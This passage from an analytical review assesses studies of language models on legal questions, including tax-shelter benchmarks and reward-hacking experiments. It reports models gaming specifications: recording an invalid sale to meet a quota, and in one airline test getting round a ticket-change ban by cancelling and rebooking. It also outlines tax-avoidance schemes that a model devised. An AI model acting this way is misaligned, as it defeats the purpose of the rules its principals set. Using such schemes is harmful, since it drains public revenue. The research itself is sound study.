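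Models gave the same verdict under all nine phrasings in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. A model that always replied "yes", or chose option A, would also give inconsistent verdicts, because it would find the policyholder covered under five phrasings and not covered under the other four. The smallest instruction-trained Llama model split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes. Such a split is consistent with agreement bias, a model's tendency to accept the proposition put to it, and may not reflect any judgment about insurance.

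GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same verdict under all nine phrasings on only five disputes, but under at least seven phrasings on 125. Much of the disagreement came from awkward phrasings. "Do you disagree with the following statement?" produced 21% of all the minority verdicts, while the plain yes-or-no question produced 3%. The researchers acknowledge that people also find it hard to disagree with a negative statement. Even without the four most troublesome phrasings, the models were unanimous in only a third of cases.

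The other 14 were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and most had little or no training beyond predicting text and following instructions. Purushothama and colleagues chose them because judges had argued that exposure to so much ordinary English makes models good guides to ordinary meaning. The results are a fair response to that argument, but they are weak evidence about the products a tax authority would use in 2026.

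Arbel and Hoffman (2026) provide some evidence on newer models in *Generative Gap Filling*. They described disputes under 145 recently filed commercial contracts and asked three models whether one party should win and, in a separate session, whether the other should. The two answers were consistent about 85% of the time. Some of the inconsistency may be random, since the models might also have changed their answers if asked the same question twice. Either way, a lawyer can gain an advantage by choosing which question to ask, a practice Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping". Wording can also make a model refuse to answer rather than change its verdict.

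Naming a wrong answer in the question lowers accuracy more than reversing the question does. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, gave five models the facts of Chinese criminal cases and asked them to choose the crime from four options, three of which lawyers easily confuse with the correct one. In one version, the question asked whether the defendant had committed one of the wrong crimes "or other crime". The facts and options stayed the same, but accuracy fell by 11% to 27% of its original level. GPT-3.5 dropped from 67% correct to 52%. All the models are old. The most robust was Farui, which its developer had trained for legal work.

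### Renaming the facts

Hu and colleagues also changed the facts in ways that should not matter, and some of these changes resemble relabelling. Replacing an everyday word with a synonym had almost no effect. Replacing words that bore on the elements of the crime with everyday synonyms also did little harm, but replacing them with legal synonyms cut accuracy by 5% to 10% of its original level. The models seem to have relied more on legal vocabulary than on ordinary description, so an adviser might be able to sway them by renaming a loan.

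Legal near-synonyms rarely mean quite the same thing. If a case report changed "took the money" to "misappropriated the money", many lawyers would infer something about whose money it was and how the defendant came to hold it. Legal experts chose the replacements in *J&H* to keep the facts the same, but part of the fall may still come from models responding correctly to small differences in meaning. The contracts in the cash-advance test avoid this problem by stating the payments and the risk in full.

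Adding someone's opinion had the largest effects. The researchers ended the facts with a sentence such as "A pupil thought that the perpetrator committed" one of the wrong crimes. This lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67% to 55%, even though a child's opinion is not evidence. A lawyer's or judge's opinion lowered it to about 50%. The Llama 3 model tested lost more than 40% of its original accuracy when given these professional opinions.

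An inserted opinion, like a contract's title, adds a conclusion without changing the facts, and tax arrangements often come with such opinions. In *Otay*, the law firms' opinions spared the partnership a penalty but did not save its deduction, so a model reading the same file would need to judge the deduction separately from the penalty. The experiment suggests that older models would have struggled to do this, and it would be easy to repeat on current models with a real opinion letter.

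Some evidence on newer models comes from outside law. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemma 4 26B, when checking other models' answers, noticed citations to internet standards that later ones had replaced. The test used 48 such replacements. When the prompt included a correct line from the official record, the models caught all or nearly all of the outdated citations. They caught fewer when the line stated only that no replacement was recorded, although a gap in a record doesn't prove that a document is current.

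When given both documents but no record, the models flagged replacements much more often than updates, which amend a standard without replacing it. But every update they flagged had a title nearly identical to the older document's, and an unplanned analysis suggested that the models treated this similarity as evidence of replacement.

Models released in the past year or so can still rely on a status line or a title. The study covers one collection of technical documents and is not presented as evidence that models defer to records in general. Nobody had written those titles to mislead. The same method would be easy to apply to contracts, with a recital such as "the parties agree that this is not a loan" replacing the record line.

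### Changing the terms of the deal

Testing whether a model responds to changes in substance matters as much as testing whether it ignores changes in labels, because a model that ignored every change would pass the second test. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) altered real contracts so that they contradicted themselves or the law, producing more than 7,500 contracts with ten kinds of defect, including missing terms and inconsistent use of defined terms. Noticing such contradictions can help expose disguised loans, because a contract may call the deal a "purchase" in one place and demand repayment regardless of sales in another.

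Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 91% of one set of contracts whose terminology had been made inconsistent. But its reported accuracy and precision (the share of flags that are right) imply that it also flagged about 95% of the unaltered contracts, so its flags were no help in telling the two groups apart. GPT-4o-mini flagged fewer contracts but was also wrong more than half the time.

These models are small and superseded, and some of their apparent false alarms may be correct, since real contracts contain mistakes. *CLAUSE* is therefore weak evidence about whether models can spot a contradiction between a title and a clause.

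Arbel and Hoffman changed the substance of contracts more thoroughly and tested better models. They took three signed contracts, hid a negotiated clause in each, and asked models and people to choose its meaning from four options. The six models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were right 88% of the time, compared with 55% for laypeople and nearly 60% for lawyers. The researchers then had the contracts redrafted to favour the opposite party but kept the same questions and options. Accuracy fell to 60%, presumably still measured against the original clause.

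The fall is evidence in the models' favor, because the redrafting would have made no difference if they had only been reciting what such contracts usually contain. It is unclear how far the answers should have moved, since nobody negotiated the redrafted contracts and they have no true hidden clause. The experiment also kept the type of deal and changed its terms, so it resembles the comparison between the disguised loan and the genuine sale. It includes nothing like the comparison between the two loans.

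In another version, the models saw the contract's title, the dispute and the four options, but not the contract's text. They still answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most contracts are what their titles suggest, so a model trained on millions of them has good reason to rely on a title. The exception among the three contracts was an artist's contract with unusual terms, on which accuracy without the text fell almost to chance.

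The models also had trouble with unusual terms when they could read the rest of the contract. In a larger set of 119 contracts, they recovered 94% of the hidden clauses that followed the usual market or legal default, but only 60% of those that departed from it. All six models missed the same five clauses, including one that let a licensee pass on its rights to anyone without the licensor's consent. Arbel and Hoffman used a model to classify the clauses as usual or unusual, so the exact gap is uncertain. A disguised loan is an unusual deal under a usual name, whereas the parties to these contracts had no particular reason to choose misleading names.

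## Tests on real tax shelters

Most of the experiments so far used invented situations. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek and colleagues instead tested models on schemes that taxpayers have used to avoid American tax. Their dataset is named after the policy proposal in *Shelter Check* (Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, 2022).

### What the dataset contains

Shelter Check has 36 strategies. Twenty-nine come from the "listed transactions", a public registry of abusive schemes kept by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Four come from court decisions, two from well-known drafting flaws in the 2017 tax law, and one from an IRS news release. Blair-Stanek and colleagues left out schemes that rely on putting a doubtful value on an asset, because such schemes don't depend on the legal text.

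The public sources omit the details a taxpayer would need to carry out a scheme, so tax lawyers had to reconstruct them. Each strategy took at least nine hours of expert work, and one took 40. Many such lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour, which is why the dataset is small.

Every strategy has the same five parts. The first strategy in the dataset is a good example.

| Part | What it contains | Example from strategy 1 |
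|---|---|---|
| Authorities | The statutes, regulations, rulings, treaties and cases that the scheme relies on | Section 1015(b) of the tax code |
| Background | Facts that must already be true | A foreign person, FP, owns an asset with a basis of $100 and a market value of $20 |
| Goals | What the scheme should achieve | An American taxpayer, T, reports a loss of $80, and FP keeps property rights worth $20 |
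| Steps | What the parties do | FP puts the asset into a trust; later, T alone gets the power to take the property of a subtrust |
| Analysis | A numbered legal argument that the steps meet the goals | The trust takes over FP's basis of $100 |

An asset's basis, usually its purchase price, is the figure used to measure the owner's gain or loss. FP's asset has lost $80 in value, but FP can't use the loss because FP is a foreigner who owes no American tax, while T owes American tax and has no loss to report. Under section 1015(b), the trust keeps FP's basis of $100. American law also generally treats a person who alone can take a trust's property as the property's owner for tax purposes. If the subtrust then sells the asset for $20, the $80 loss goes on T's tax return, although FP bore it.

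The tax code blocks a simpler version of this plan. If FP had given T the asset, T would have had to measure any loss from the asset's $20 value at the time of the gift, so a sale for $20 would have produced no loss. Section 1015(b), which covers other transfers into trusts, has no such limit. A judge looking for the statute's purpose could infer from the gift rule that Congress did not want people to transfer their unused losses to someone else.

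The lawyers also wrote a sabotaged version of each strategy by replacing one step so that the scheme definitely fails. In strategy 1, the new step gives the power over the subtrust to FP instead of T, so T gets no tax benefit.

### Viable and correct

Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked whether the claim that each strategy met its goals was "viable" and whether it was "correct". A viable claim has a reasonable basis in the law, even if it is probably wrong. They chose this standard because, in their account, a taxpayer who discloses a strategy with a reasonable basis can avoid penalties. A claim is correct only if the legal authorities fully support it. Many tax shelters are viable but not correct, so they would lose in court, and the taxpayers who use them hope to avoid an audit.

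That account of penalties is somewhat too generous to taxpayers. The law that created section 7701(o) in 2010 also introduced a penalty for transactions without economic substance, equal to 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction. A taxpayer cannot escape this penalty by citing a reasonable basis or a lawyer's opinion. So whether a scheme is safe from penalties can also depend on its substance.

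The models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. In the main test, they received the authorities, the background and the steps, but not the lawyers' analysis. The table gives the number of strategies, out of 36, for which each model answered yes.

| Model | Real, viable | Real, correct | Sabotaged, viable | Sabotaged, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
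| o3 | 35 | 26 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude 4 | 35 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 34 | 31 | 14 | 0 |

All three models answered yes less often when the standard was stricter, so they do seem to distinguish an arguable claim from a sound one. They also correctly classified nearly all the real schemes as viable. But Claude 4 accepted more than half of the sabotaged schemes, none of which an expert would have found viable.

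The dataset amounts to 36 matched pairs, each made up of a real scheme and a sabotaged version that differs by one step. A model passes a pair if it judges the real scheme viable and the sabotaged one not viable. The published totals don't show exactly how many pairs each model passed, but they narrow the number to a small range. Since o3 accepted 35 real schemes and rejected 24 sabotaged ones, it must have passed 23 or 24 pairs. By the same reasoning, Gemini 2.5 passed between 20 and 22, and Claude 4 passed 15 or 16.

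### Why the models approved broken schemes

Blair-Stanek and colleagues attribute these errors to agreement bias. Llama 3.3 70B, an older and smaller model they used as a baseline, was more prone to it than the other three models.

The test can't fully confirm that diagnosis, because "yes" always meant that the scheme worked. A model biased toward answering "yes" would make the same mistakes as one that favors taxpayers in doubtful cases, or one that can't analyze trusts well enough to detect the broken step. Asking whether the scheme *fails* would help separate these explanations. Purushothama and colleagues did something similar with their insurance disputes, and the verdicts often changed.

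While writing the sabotaged steps, the lawyers found that the models kept making unwarranted factual assumptions that would allow the scheme to work, which suggests that excessive charity was part of the problem. This is a natural mistake for systems trained to be helpful, but it is serious when a system screens tax returns, because a taxpayer's documents will often leave room for a favourable assumption.

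The lawyers' written analysis also affected the answers. With it, Claude 4 called 33 of the real strategies correct, up from 22. The number rose from 26 to 29 for o3 but fell from 31 to 27 for Gemini 2.5. The analysis argues only that the scheme works, like the opinion letters the partnership obtained in *Otay*. It contains real legal arguments, unlike the schoolchild's guess in the Chinese criminal cases, so a model may have had good reason to change its answer. But if a well-written memorandum can raise a model's approval rate from 61% to 92%, advisers will include one with every scheme. Blair-Stanek and colleagues did not test how the models respond to an equally competent analysis of a sabotaged scheme, which would be useful to know.

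### What a tax agency would get

A tax agency could use a model to screen possible loopholes and flag the ones that seem to work. Suppose the agency has 1,000 candidate schemes, of which 50 work. On the "viable" question, o3 accepted 35 of 36 real schemes (97%) and 12 of 36 sabotaged ones (33%). At those rates, it would flag about 49 of the 50 working schemes and 317 of the 950 broken ones, so about 13% of its roughly 365 flagged schemes would work. Claude 4 would flag about 576 schemes, of which 8% would work, and Gemini 2.5 would flag about 417, of which 11% would work.

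For half of o3's flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 33% to about 5%. The estimates are also rough because they rest on few schemes. With 12 errors in 36 trials, o3's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 50%, and the share of its flags that are correct would fall from 20% to 9% across that range.

Whether 13% is good enough depends on how the flags are used. If a lawyer charging $1,000 an hour spends three hours on each one, reviewing all 365 costs about $1.1 million, or roughly $23,000 for each working scheme found. Reviewing all 1,000 candidates would cost $60,000 per working scheme. Liberty Global sought a refund far larger than any of these amounts, so an agency looking for gaps in the law could easily justify the expense. The same error rate would be intolerable if each flag led to an accusation against a taxpayer.

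The proportion of working schemes may also be higher than 5%. In a later experiment, one model wrote 36 strategies from scratch, and an expert gave 11 of them top grades. If the same proportion of candidates worked, 56% of o3's flags would be correct. However, the model in that experiment had an advantage, because it received authorities that had already supported a known shelter.

The sabotaged schemes should be harder to reject than many ordinary bad ideas, because each is a close copy of a working scheme with a single fault added. But the lawyers had also edited them to remove ambiguities that confused the models, so the test could make o3 look either worse or better than it would be in practice.

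### The perfect score on sabotaged schemes

On the "correct" question, none of the three models accepted any sabotaged scheme, and o3 accepted 26 of the 36 real ones. Taken at face value, these results would make o3 an excellent filter, since at the same rates it would flag about 36 of the 50 working schemes and nothing else.

But the zeros are weak evidence of the models' ability because of how the lawyers wrote the test. At first, the models called some of the sabotaged schemes correct. The lawyers then rewrote the faulty steps to expressly rule out the models' mistaken assumptions, and repeated this until all three models scored zero. The lawyers did not track answers to the "viable" question while editing, so those scores are more informative, although the editing probably lowered them too.

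In another part of the study, o3 and Claude 4 found all 193 steps of the written analysis viable because the lawyers had also revised that analysis to answer every objection the two models raised. Gemini 2.5 rejected eight steps, partly on grounds that the lawyers considered nonsensical.

Even a fairly obtained result of zero false alarms would leave a lot of uncertainty. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 8% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarms on 36 schemes. At that rate, it would flag 76 of the 950 broken candidates, and only about a third of its flags would be correct. A fair test would use new sabotaged schemes that nobody had adjusted to suit the models.

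### Filling in a missing step

Blair-Stanek and colleagues also tested whether models could construct shelters. In the easier task, models had to fill in one missing step of a strategy. The test covered 144 steps from 34 strategies, and the other two strategies served as worked examples. o3 graded the answers from 0 to 3, with 3 for an answer that meant the same as the original step. In an earlier check, grades from a similar model, o1, correlated at 0.89 with a human expert's.

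At best, the models earned a 3 on slightly over half the steps. All three improved with one worked example, but their scores fell again with two, for no obvious reason. The scores may understate the models' ability, because the prompt asked for any step that would meet the goals, while the graders gave full marks only for matching the original, even if a different step worked equally well.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues infer from the mediocre scores that the models had not memorised the strategies, even though the public descriptions were almost certainly in their training data. This seems reasonable for the detailed steps, since those descriptions deliberately omit many of them. The inference is weaker for the yes-or-no questions, because a model might recognise strategy 1 as a notorious shelter without being able to recall its fourth step.

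### Writing a shelter from scratch

In the harder task, two 2024 models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received only the authorities, the background and the goals, and had to devise the whole scheme. A domain expert graded the 72 resulting strategies, again from 0 to 3. To earn the top grade, a strategy had to work legally under those authorities, meet its goals and respect basic commercial reality, but it did not have to match the known scheme.

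o1-preview earned the top grade on 11 of its 36 strategies and averaged 1.47. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned it on seven and averaged 1.23. Most of o1-preview's strategies got either a 3 or a 0, so a user would have needed an expert to tell the good ones from the worthless ones.

One of o1-preview's successes appears to be new. It involves a common trust fund, which is a pool of money that a bank manages for several investors. The fund holds a straddle, a pair of bets designed so that one gains about as much as the other loses. It disposes of the losing bet while the taxpayer has the largest share of the fund, and disposes of the winning bet after the other investors' shares have grown. The taxpayer therefore reports most of the loss and little of the gain, although the two bets together earned roughly nothing.

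The IRS's *Common Trust Fund Straddle Tax Shelter* (2003) describes a similar, earlier scheme in which a fund held two bets that cancelled out. The fund sold the winning bet first and allocated the gain to investors who did not care about American tax. The taxpayer then bought an 80% share of the fund just before it sold the losing bet. If each bet had moved by $1 million, the taxpayer would have claimed a loss of $800,000.

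Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents for the new version and did not find it. They called it "entirely novel" in the preprint's abstract, but "apparently novel" in the abstract published in March 2026. The more cautious wording is better, since tax advisers keep their plans secret and somebody may have thought of it before. Either way, o1-preview had combined known legal parts in a way that experts did not recognise.

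Despite the top grade, the researchers call the strategy "probably a loser in court" in an article for tax professionals, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*. They also say that taxpayers would likely have to report it to the IRS. Still, they regard it as a warning about the risk that AI poses to tax revenue.

The IRS's reasons for rejecting the 2003 scheme suggest why the new one might fail. The offsetting bets did not change the fund's net economic position, served no purpose apart from tax and offered no reasonable prospect of profit. The IRS also reserved the right to treat some of these funds as partnerships and to divide their gains and losses according to the real economics of the deal. It extended its warning to "substantially similar" transactions, including ones that trigger the gain and the loss in separate tax years. These are all substance-over-form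 responses, and the IRS could apply each of them to the new scheme.

### Models as graders

An automated search would need a model to grade the candidates that other models produce. Blair-Stanek and colleagues had o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 grade a subset of the 72 strategies, using the same instructions as the expert.

The models' grades matched the expert's poorly. The rank correlation with the expert's grades was 0.48 for both o3 and Gemini 2.5 and 0.30 for Claude 4, where 1 means that two graders put the strategies in the same order and 0 means that their orderings are unrelated. Claude 4 never gave a grade of 0, and it graded half of the strategies more generously than the expert did.

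This result helps explain the sabotaged schemes. A grader choosing a number from 0 to 3 has no statement to agree with, so Claude 4's generous grades look more like leniency or a failure to notice faults than a habit of saying yes. The result also casts doubt on the calculation for tax agencies, because the candidates in a real search would resemble these unedited strategies more than the tidy ones in the dataset. However, the agreement between human experts is unknown. Grading a new tax strategy requires legal judgment, and a second expert might not have matched the first very closely either.

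### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Shelter Check on 2026 models or a detailed critique of it by an outside tax lawyer. Blair-Stanek and colleagues released only five of the 36 strategies, to keep the rest out of training data and away from people who want to sell shelters. They shared the full set with IRS researchers and offer it to others under an agreement. Restricting access is sensible, but it makes the results harder to update. The models they tested are now well behind the best ones, so the error rates above are poor estimates for current systems.

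Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, studied a related weakness in somewhat newer models. They took tax cases from SARA and inserted a sentence that contradicted one of the facts. In one case, Alice earns $39,212 and she and Bob file separate returns. The altered version also states that they file jointly. The model could return a tax amount, or none if the facts did not determine one. GPT-5 mini returned $6,621, the right answer for the original case, as if the contradiction were not there.

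Four of the six models (GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5) were accurate on the original cases. On the contradictory cases, they gave the original answer 63% to 76% of the time and declined to answer at most 15% of the time. When Sadowski and Chudziak instead asked the same models whether the facts were complete and consistent, the models caught 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Blocking the answer whenever this check found a contradiction lowered accuracy on the original cases by at most about five percentage points.

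It seems that a model may overlook a problem when asked to produce an answer, yet notice it when asked to look for problems. The models in Shelter Check that invented helpful facts may have done something similar. If so, an agency should ask a model to find the step at which a scheme fails, not just whether the scheme is viable. But this is only a suggestion, because the evidence comes from a related task. A reader can see a contradiction between "jointly" and "separately" in the text, but must know what a power over a trust does to notice that the wrong person holds it.

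### Working on the text and surviving in court

None of the scores so far measures substance-over-form judgment, because of how Blair-Stanek and colleagues assembled the legal materials. Each file contains the authorities on which a scheme is built, and the lawyers cut long documents down to the portions the scheme relies on. The files would therefore normally omit doctrines that would defeat the scheme, such as the economic substance and step transaction doctrines. These cuts can also remove clues to a statute's purpose. For example, Strategy 1 does not rely on the rule that limits losses on gifts, so a file trimmed this way would leave out the best evidence that Congress might have objected.

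The questions then told the models to judge each scheme on the information and authorities provided. A model could still have used its knowledge of anti-abuse doctrines, and the lawyers expected some outside knowledge. For example, they faulted Gemini 2.5 for not knowing that an American company owes no tax on dividends from a wholly owned American subsidiary. But the models had no instructions on which outside law to apply and which to ignore. If the dataset included *Gregory*, the expected answer would be that her plan was viable, and a model might lose a point for rejecting the plan as the Supreme Court did.

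The sabotaged schemes don't test substance either. They fail because a step no longer meets a written condition, such as the one on who holds the power over the subtrust. A model can therefore do well on the dataset by telling which schemes satisfy the text, without being able to tell which of those a court would still reject.

The closest test of substance-over-form judgment is the question of whether the real schemes are "correct". Gemini 2.5 called 31 of the 36 correct, the most of any model, although the IRS lists most of them as abusive. Claude 4 called 22 correct, the fewest. These counts don't show which model was most easily fooled, because Blair-Stanek and colleagues give no answer key for this question, and a yes may have been right under the legal authorities the models were given. Claude 4 may have rejected 14 schemes because it recognised tax abuse, or because it misread the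 trust rules.

Complying with the text of the statute does less to protect a tax strategy in American courts after *Liberty Global*. The tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah ranks that decision as the most significant of the government's three recent victories under the economic substance doctrine (*Avi-Yonah on the Revival of Economic Substance*, TaxProf Blog, 2026). A similar caution applies in Germany, where a project quoted in Schneier's *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026) used language models to find a substantial number of apparently unrecorded loopholes in the country's law. The project's members accept that courts neutralize most such exploits through interpretation.

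A government that wants to repair its statutes should care about a loophole in the text even if judges would probably close it, since litigation takes years and Judge Eid's dissent was one vote short of prevailing. When an auditor decides whether a particular taxpayer owes more, the answer may depend entirely on the doctrine. Shelter Check is much better evidence about using models to find loopholes in statutes than about using them in audits.

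The dataset could support a test of the second use with little new drafting. The IRS has published its objections to many listed transactions, including the 2003 straddle scheme, and the four strategies from court decisions come with rulings. An examiner could add the anti-abuse doctrines to each file, ask the model whether a court would deny the benefit and why, and compare its reasons with those of the IRS or the judge. The court decisions would make a better answer key than the IRS notices, which present only one side's arguments, but they cover only four strategies.

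The examiner would also need schemes that satisfy the text and deserve to succeed. Every scheme in the dataset is one the government has publicly attacked, one that exploits a known flaw in the 2017 law, or a deliberately broken version. *Cottage Savings* and *Summa Holdings* would be good first examples to add.

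## Experiments in which models search rules for loopholes

The models in Shelter Check wrote each tax strategy in one attempt and received no feedback on whether it worked. Real tax advisers get feedback, so they can keep the plans that work and adjust when the law changes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studied what a model finds when it can use feedback to search a set of rules.

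Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model produces several answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give answers like the best ones. Models often learn to score well without doing what the developer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. A regulation resembles a scoring system because it attaches benefits and penalties to measurable facts and leaves much of its purpose unstated. Liu and colleagues therefore expected that a model rewarded under a regulation would find its loopholes without being asked.

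### Rules with the later amendments removed

The SocioHack benchmark contains 72 simulated rule systems. The researchers rebuilt 32 of them from real regulations on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy, drug patents and airline tickets. People had found loopholes in all 32, and later amendments closed the loopholes. The researchers removed these amendments and kept them as an answer key.

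For another 20 systems, GPT-5.1 wrote rules around a planted loophole, and people checked the results. GPT-5.1 then rewrote each system to take place in an invented world, such as a magical academy, while keeping the structure of the rules and the loophole. This tests whether a model needs to recognise the real institution to find the loophole.

The main model in the experiment was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from 2025. It received the text of a regulation, a role to play, and a table of points. An airline passenger, for example, earned one point for each dollar saved and 50 for reaching the destination. The prompt asked for a high score, not for loopholes. Training then repeated five steps:

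1. Qwen3 writes six plans in ordinary language.
2. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as the simulator, translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences from a written description of the institution, and adds up the points. Qwen3 never sees the list or the description.
3. A plan that breaks a current rule earns a reward of 0. Any other plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the valid plans.
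4. Training makes plans with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
5. When a plan has exploited a loophole, Gemini writes a new rule to close it, called a patch, and Qwen3 receives the longer list of rules in the next round.

Ten rounds produce 60 plans for each system. The reward depends only on compliance with the current rules and on the outcome for the person following the plan, so it does not penalize plans that defeat the regulation's purpose.

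### Counting rediscoveries

Gemini also marked the plans by checking each one against every amendment in the answer key to see whether it exploited the weakness that the amendment had closed. Recall is the share of amendments that at least one plan matched, and precision is the share of plans that matched at least one amendment. On the 32 historical systems, the trained Qwen3 reached a recall of 61.25% and a precision of 90.85%.

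The old American drug-patent rules, for instance, let a brand-name company repeatedly delay a cheaper generic version, by 30 months each time. Congress limited each generic application to one such delay in 2003. Qwen3's first successful plans exploited the repeated delays. Its next ones used settlements that pay the generic company to wait, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later plans used tactics that Congress has considered bills to restrict but has not passed them. Liu and colleagues point out that this sequence follows the real order of reform. But Qwen3's training data probably covered both reforms and the debate over the bills, so the sequence is not much evidence of foresight.

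To check Gemini's marking, two people labelled 100 pairs of plans and amendments without seeing its answers, and a third person settled their disagreements. Gemini's answers agreed with the final labels on 93 pairs. Only three of the 50 pairs it marked as matches were wrong, so most of the rediscoveries are probably genuine.

The scoring looks more generous in the airline example. Liu and colleagues credit a single paragraph with matching nine of the ten airline amendments. Its main idea is hidden-city ticketing, in which a traveller buys a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and gets off at the stopover. The amendments also cover return legs, back-to-back tickets and visa checks, none of which the paragraph mentions, so Liu and colleagues must have read it very broadly to credit it with at least two of these. They also credit its advice to compare fuel surcharges, which sounds like ordinary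 shopping.

### How much the training added

Liu and colleagues compared training with three search methods that leave the model unchanged. Repeated sampling draws all 60 plans from the original Qwen3 without feedback. Repeated prompting adds the growing list of patches to the prompt. Evolutionary search combines and alters the best plans found so far.

| Method | Historical: precision | Historical: recall | Planted loopholes: recall | Invented worlds: recall |
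|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repeated sampling | 84.34% | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 79.32% | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 78.73% | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.85% | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

The historical percentages are consistent with an answer key of ten amendments per system, or 320 in all. If so, Qwen3 would have found 196 with training and 172 with plain sampling, a difference of less than one amendment per system. In the invented worlds, plain sampling did better than training by more than eight percentage points. Qwen3 could apparently find most of these loopholes before anyone rewarded it for doing so.

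Recall may understate the benefit of training, because it counts a loophole as found no matter how low the plan scores. In a social-media system, the trained model's best score was about 25 times the best score from repeated prompting. Training on the historical systems also improved results on the other systems. The best version of a model trained only on historical systems found over 15 percentage points more of the planted amendments than models trained directly on the planted systems, though choosing the best version afterwards inflates this gap.

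The models may have found the historical loopholes by remembering them, since hidden-city ticketing and the drug-patent disputes are well documented. The results from the invented worlds are the best evidence against this, because no model had read about those worlds' institutions. But the invented loopholes follow ten familiar patterns, such as crowding just under a threshold, so a model could succeed by recognising a pattern it had seen elsewhere.

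A bigger gap in the evidence is that every system contains a known loophole, so a precision of 91% doesn't show how often the model would report a loophole in a sound rule. Liu and colleagues also count plans that match no amendment as novel discoveries. These make up 12.8% of the distinct plans on the historical systems. Some may be real loopholes that no regulator has noticed, but others may be useless or innocent.

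A test with a single right answer per puzzle gave much lower scores. For *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) had lawyers plant a serious flaw in real legislation, for example by changing a definition so that the law no longer prohibited conduct everyone would expect to be illegal. Six models from 2025 received the original and altered texts and had to identify the flaw. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 10% of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points.

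The two results conflict less than they seem to. Qwen3 had 60 attempts and about ten targets in each historical system, and it could succeed with a general idea that regulators had already encountered in practice. The models in *Legal Zero-Days* had to trace one specific change through the text. A legislature checking a draft bill needs both abilities, and the ability to trace a specific change seems to have been much weaker, at least in 2025.

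Liu and colleagues trained only open-weight models. Four other models reached recalls between 46% and 52%, below plain sampling from Qwen3. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) offers some evidence on closed models. In each of its eight settings, a model can score well by doing something its user would not want, such as recording an invalid sale to reach a quota. Every leading model tested did so at least sometimes in most of the settings, with Grok 4 the worst and two Claude models the best.

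They also compared four open-weight models with versions that had received further reinforcement learning for reasoning, which raised the rate of such behaviour by 32% to 170% of its original level. This suggests that training makes models more inclined to exploit a scoring system, though SocioHack leaves some doubt about how much training improves their ability to find loopholes. But recording an invalid sale breaks the rules outright, so these rates do not measure loophole-finding in the strict sense.

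### Why the patches failed

Suppose a government funds schools by their graduation rates, and a school persuades weak students to leave in their final year. A patch that forbids this in the final year would still let the school do it a year earlier. The loophole exists because students who leave aren't counted in the rate. Counting everyone who ever enrolled would close it, however and whenever the school got students to leave.

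Many of Gemini's patches resembled the ban on final-year departures. Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds on five historical systems. Scores mostly peaked early, but Qwen3 kept finding loopholes. In the airline system, it found 65, and Gemini wrote 54 patches. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, later plans used the same exploit, reworded to fit the patches. Liu and colleagues explain that the patches often restricted the visible item that had earned points but not the mechanism behind it.

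Multiplying every penalty by 20 did not solve the problem either. The first loophole took longer to appear, but recall hardly changed. The penalties applied to events such as account suspension, so a plan that avoided those events was not penalized. Making the model's outputs less random reduced average recall from 0.70 to 0.57. However, the researchers tested this on only three systems, and the drop probably represents four fewer amendments out of 30.

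It would be useful to know whether a patch stating the regulation's purpose would have lasted longer. *Claude Opus 4.5*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a small example from Anthropic's system card for that model. In a test, an airline's policy barred changes to basic economy tickets. The model found that it could cancel a booking and make a new one, or move the customer to a higher cabin class, which did allow changes. When Anthropic stated that the policy was meant to prevent any path to a change, the behaviour stopped.

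Under the step transaction doctrine, a court might well treat cancelling and rebooking as a change. The upgrade is harder to condemn, because a customer who pays for a better ticket has arguably bought the right to change it, even if the model was supposed to refuse in the airline test. Stating the purpose settled the matter by telling the model how broadly to read the ban. This may work less well on a model trained with rewards for getting round rules, since the statement of purpose is one more text to satisfy.

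### Searching a formal model of tax law

A search can also find loopholes without a language model doing the searching. In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) tested this on the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, a notorious arrangement that multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020. In outline, profits from a patent or similar right passed through Irish and Dutch companies to a tax haven.

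The researchers translated parts of several countries' company and tax laws into Prolog, which Jurayj and colleagues also used for the SARA tax cases. An American company starts with a technology patent. At each step it can create a subsidiary, license the patent or transfer it. A search program tried thousands of sequences, increasingly favouring sequences that left the company more profit after tax.

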